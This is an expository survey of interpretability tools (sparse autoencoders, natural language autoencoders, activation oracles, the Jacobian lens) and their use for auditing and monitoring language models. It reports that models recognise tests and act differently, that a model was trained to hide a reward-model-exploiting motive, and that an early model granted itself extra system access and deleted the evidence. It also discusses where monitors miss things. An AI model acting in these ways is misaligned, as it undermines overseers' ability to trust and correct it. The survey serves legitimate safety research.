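Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained autoencoders holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A tilt of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room for learning, and training also determined when each feature was active. When they fixed this at random, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The fully random versions still did well enough to show that a respectable score on these tests is weak evidence for a feature.

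Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, whereas the true features of a real model are unknown. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best found 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. This is discouraging for safety research, where the interesting features may be rare. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of autoencoders.

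### Different runs, different features

If autoencoders recovered the features a model uses, two trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers that training starts from. They paired the features in one dictionary with those in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by direction and once by activation weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each measure (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

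Dictionaries of about 131,000 features from separate training runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others.

Some of the missing features were meaningful. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but one feature without a good match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would have missed it. Autoencoders trained with the λ penalty agreed more often than those that keep the k most active features. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had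 found over 90% agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a single feature can still pass Harding's tests, but a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the dictionary of 34 million features.

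### Learned features against simple probes

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether learned features help detect harmful requests to the chatbot Gemma 2 9B. Many of the requests included jailbreaks, additions designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

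The researchers compared classifiers that used a few learned features with an ordinary linear probe that used all of a layer's activations. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected the learned features to do better on the test prompts, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit accidental patterns.

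Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single learned feature could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar new prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent.

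Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, the autoencoder had none to find, and the probe succeeded by combining many concepts. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. But anyone who wants to detect harmful requests can label examples too, so the comparison is a fair test of usefulness.

The learned features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers corrected this before training the probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods can detect such flaws about as well. They also found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary probes by adding autoencoders. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel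 Nanda worked on both, but Smith and colleagues cite other groups that got similarly disappointing results when they used learned features to steer models or make them forget things.

### What the laboratories use learned features for now

In the same report, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. In December 2025, the team explained its broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on specific safety problems, measuring progress with practical tasks. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, since nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

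*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The paper notes that sparse autoencoders did not beat this simpler kind of steering, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

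The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to look for. They have helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place, and uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that results conflict because autoencoders have been used for two different tasks. The failures mostly involve acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, for which a researcher can collect examples and train a probe, while the successes mostly involve discovering unknown concepts, for which there are no examples to collect. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* likewise calls the loss of interest in autoencoders an overcorrection.

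Peng and colleagues' distinction is persuasive, but errors are hardest to notice during discovery. A researcher who uses a dictionary to look for unknown concepts can't tell which ones it has missed, and a feature may mislead them if its name fits only the inputs that activate it most strongly. A discovery therefore needs a separate test. For example, heatmaps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the source tag, and editing the photographs confirmed it.

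Anthropic kept developing the method for longer. In its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This could help researchers choose features that meet the Use condition as well as the Information condition. In the June edition, Der, Kamath and Thompson introduced "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders.

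In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can yield benefits within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was proving tractable.

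## How a language model's activations are put into words

After a sparse autoencoder learns its features, someone has to work out what each one means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that removes that step. One language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description.

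### From activation to text and back

The activation comes from one layer of the original model at a single token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two more copies of that model:

- The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and outputs a rebuilt activation.

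Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts the two copies to minimise the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, rescaled to a length of 1, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The researchers report the result as the share of variation reproduced:

1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

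The reconstructor learns through small changes to its weights that bring each rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer chooses words, and training can't adjust that choice gradually, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to its original style.

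The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Suppose a model stores dogs, bridges and taxes in three evenly spaced directions, as in the superposition example, and each text mentions one of the three, with all three equally common. The table shows the best score a reconstructor could reach with each of four sets of descriptions.

| Dog texts | Bridge texts | Tax texts | Variation reproduced |
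|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | "bridge" | "tax" | 100% |
| "bridge" | "tax" | "dog" | 100% |
| "dog or bridge" | "dog or bridge" | "tax" | 50% |
| "a text" | "a text" | "a text" | 0% |

Every statement in the second set is false, but the set scores as well as the first because the reconstructor learns during the same training what each word stands for. It also scores better than the third set, which is true but vague.

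The descriptions are readable because of a preparatory stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the beginnings of many texts and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one broke off. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learned from these guesses, paired with activations from the model being explained. This training alone reproduced 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and joint training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. When the researchers skipped the preparatory stage in early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

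### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In five tests, they knew some of the information an activation should contain and checked whether the descriptions conveyed it. Scores rose with training for all three models, although some gains were small. On a text classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results compare NLAs with each other but don't show that NLAs are necessary.

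They also checked the descriptions for hidden codes. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the words' meaning rather than their exact form. This doesn't rule out a code like the one in the second row of the table, because the French word for "bridge" would still stand for dogs.

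Two further experiments tested whether the model uses the information in a description, Harding's second condition. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time.

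Adding "mouse" to a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The other experiment is better evidence for Use because the edit did not contain the answer. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers much more common. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and seemed impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

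### Signs that Claude recognised a test

Anthropic used NLAs in auditing Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model reads that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

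To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned being tested.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. In another control, 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the grader flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

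Nobody can observe what the model "believes" about being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were too small to rule out chance.

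These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages themselves mean little. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. One description counted as showing awareness of being tested read "Consistent with swebench task format", which may show only that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it, and descriptions of tokens right beside such statements did not mention a test.

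### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

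An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found that the NLA's output described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

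The agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which NLAs are designed to supply. When the agent could search only the first-stage training data, it usually found the Oxford documents quickly, and the NLA did not help.

The verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so its mentions of the study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Since the copy had no other source of knowledge, these mentions could still help an auditor find out what the model had learned. But they are weaker evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depend at least partly on the activation.

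### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain fabricated details. One description of a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right more often about a text's theme than about names, and that most false statements were related to the text's subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual statements.

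False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect than invented quotations, which can be checked against the original text, so the researchers treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and well before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers then suspected that the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such data.

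In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how learned features affect an output, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active as the model read the question.

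In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They used a language model to split each description into separate statements and compare them with the text. In all four NLAs, more than 75% of the statements were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This may overstate the error rate, because a statement can be absent from the text and still be accurate about the model. The descriptions were still very informative. A model that saw only the description picked the correct continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

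A false detail can help the reconstructor if it resembles the truth. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three invented names, but it still conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name.

Anthropic found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They attribute this partly to the squared error, which rewards a description only if it changes the average of the activations that would fit it. For example, if an activation can point up, down, left or right, a description that correctly rules out up and down gets no reward, because left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do.

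The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy could represent either up or right, the same description now distinguishes between them, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. The table shows the share of statements that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Original model | Anthropic's NLA | Lek and colleagues' NLA | Flow-NLA |
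|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA was about as informative as the standard method, but even its best result leaves three statements in five without support.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check the descriptions written by the verbalizer and reward accurate statements. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. When they used it only in the last 50 training steps, the descriptions became substantially more accurate without becoming much vaguer.

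### Does the verbalizer read or guess?

The verbalizer never sees the text, so a specific, correct detail in a description probably came from the activation. But the verbalizer is a capable language model and can make its own inferences. If an activation carries the word "vodka", the verbalizer might write "a Russian speaker" even if the original model never made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement.

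Good reconstruction doesn't show that the descriptions are correct. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) prepared an NLA with entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors together in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. They consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Both results resemble the second row of the three-subject table.

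A description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier, similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

There is also good evidence that verbalizers' descriptions draw on the activations they are given. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to keep a word secret (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. A verbalizer that ignored its input would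 have had almost no chance of naming the right word.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a text and asked about its author's age group, its author's native language, or the period in which it was written. They then asked the same questions but gave the model only NLA descriptions of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions. The activations may have contained these facts even though the model could not state them. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have become better at inferring them, perhaps because it first learned from descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

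NLAs have done worst at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They then tested whether a grader could tell from the NLA's description if the square was the cause. The grader's score stopped rising after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method raised it much. Anthropic's original test used similar questions but asked only whether the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

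*Would This Change Your Answer?*, a 2026 study, found that reading the transcript worked just as well as NLAs and several related methods for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An NLA's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle answers specific questions, such as whether a model represents the user as a child. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the original model. It receives a question in words, with activations in place of some of the tokens. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach by extending LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, to a wider range of training tasks.

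Oracles differ from NLAs mainly in that they learn from correct answers. In LatentQA's training data, a user might tell a model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. Researchers record activations from the conversation and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, which they already know from the instruction. Training on known answers rewards the oracle for being right, which an NLA's training never does directly, but it works only for facts that someone can establish in advance.

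*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that many of LatentQA's questions can't easily be answered from the activations, so training on them may encourage guessing. For its replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be answerable from the first.

The question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles themselves and found that rewording a question could raise or lower a test score by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain they are.

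An oracle may also be unnecessary if the model will answer honestly. In a small trial, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, and it got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were in fact wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well. There is more reason to use an oracle when a model might lie, but then nobody has reliable answers for training or testing the oracle.

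### The Jacobian lens

Both kinds of verbalizer can invent things because they are language models. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July, uses a single matrix for each layer instead. The matrix estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's last layer, at the same token and at all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

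J = E [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)], for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the layer under study, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at token t′. The lens then applies the model's own final step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that this activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

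Averaging over texts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention something from how it uses that thing in one text. The average can also hide differences between texts, just as an average effect of debt would hide differences between applicants in the loan network.

The lens produces a list of words, which contains less information than a description. If it had the three directions from the superposition example, it would correctly list "dog" and "bridge" for a text about both, but the list would not show whether the dog was on the bridge or under it. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

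The lists can still be revealing. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it listed "reward" and "bias". In some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions from the activations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This ablation is stronger evidence than the lists are that the model was using this information.

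Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations with the "global workspace" that, in one theory of the human brain, makes information available for reasoning and speech. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant in models whether or not that comparison holds. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), including one in which Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

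The R-lens used rules from relevance propagation to improve the readings of early layers. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey keeps those rules and also addresses a weakness in the original lens's average, which gives equal weight to every position in the 1,000 prompts even though some positions produce very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each cluster and combine the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to run than the original lens.

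### Monitoring in December 2026

Developers want such tools partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

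Anthropic now regularly uses NLAs in pre-release audits. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its response mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra access to a computer system and then deleted the evidence. The NLAs described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

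Continuous monitoring is harder because of the computation it requires. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A lens needs only a matrix multiplication, and *Anthropic's J-Lens* estimates that checking for a short list of words adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run a model.

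Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the compute NLAs need by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. The effect depended on how widely the information was spread across tokens. Averaging over a longer window made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mostly at the first token of a response. Signs that Qwen3-8B had knowingly made up a record became easier to find, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

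Anthropic tries to confirm what NLAs report by independent methods before fully trusting it. An NLA can miss a suspicion that the model states outright a few words away, as in the blackmail test. NLAs can also raise false alarms. In Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented records, about 1% of honest transcripts triggered one. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 10,000 of every million honest conversations, and an investigator would need other evidence to tell these from real cases.
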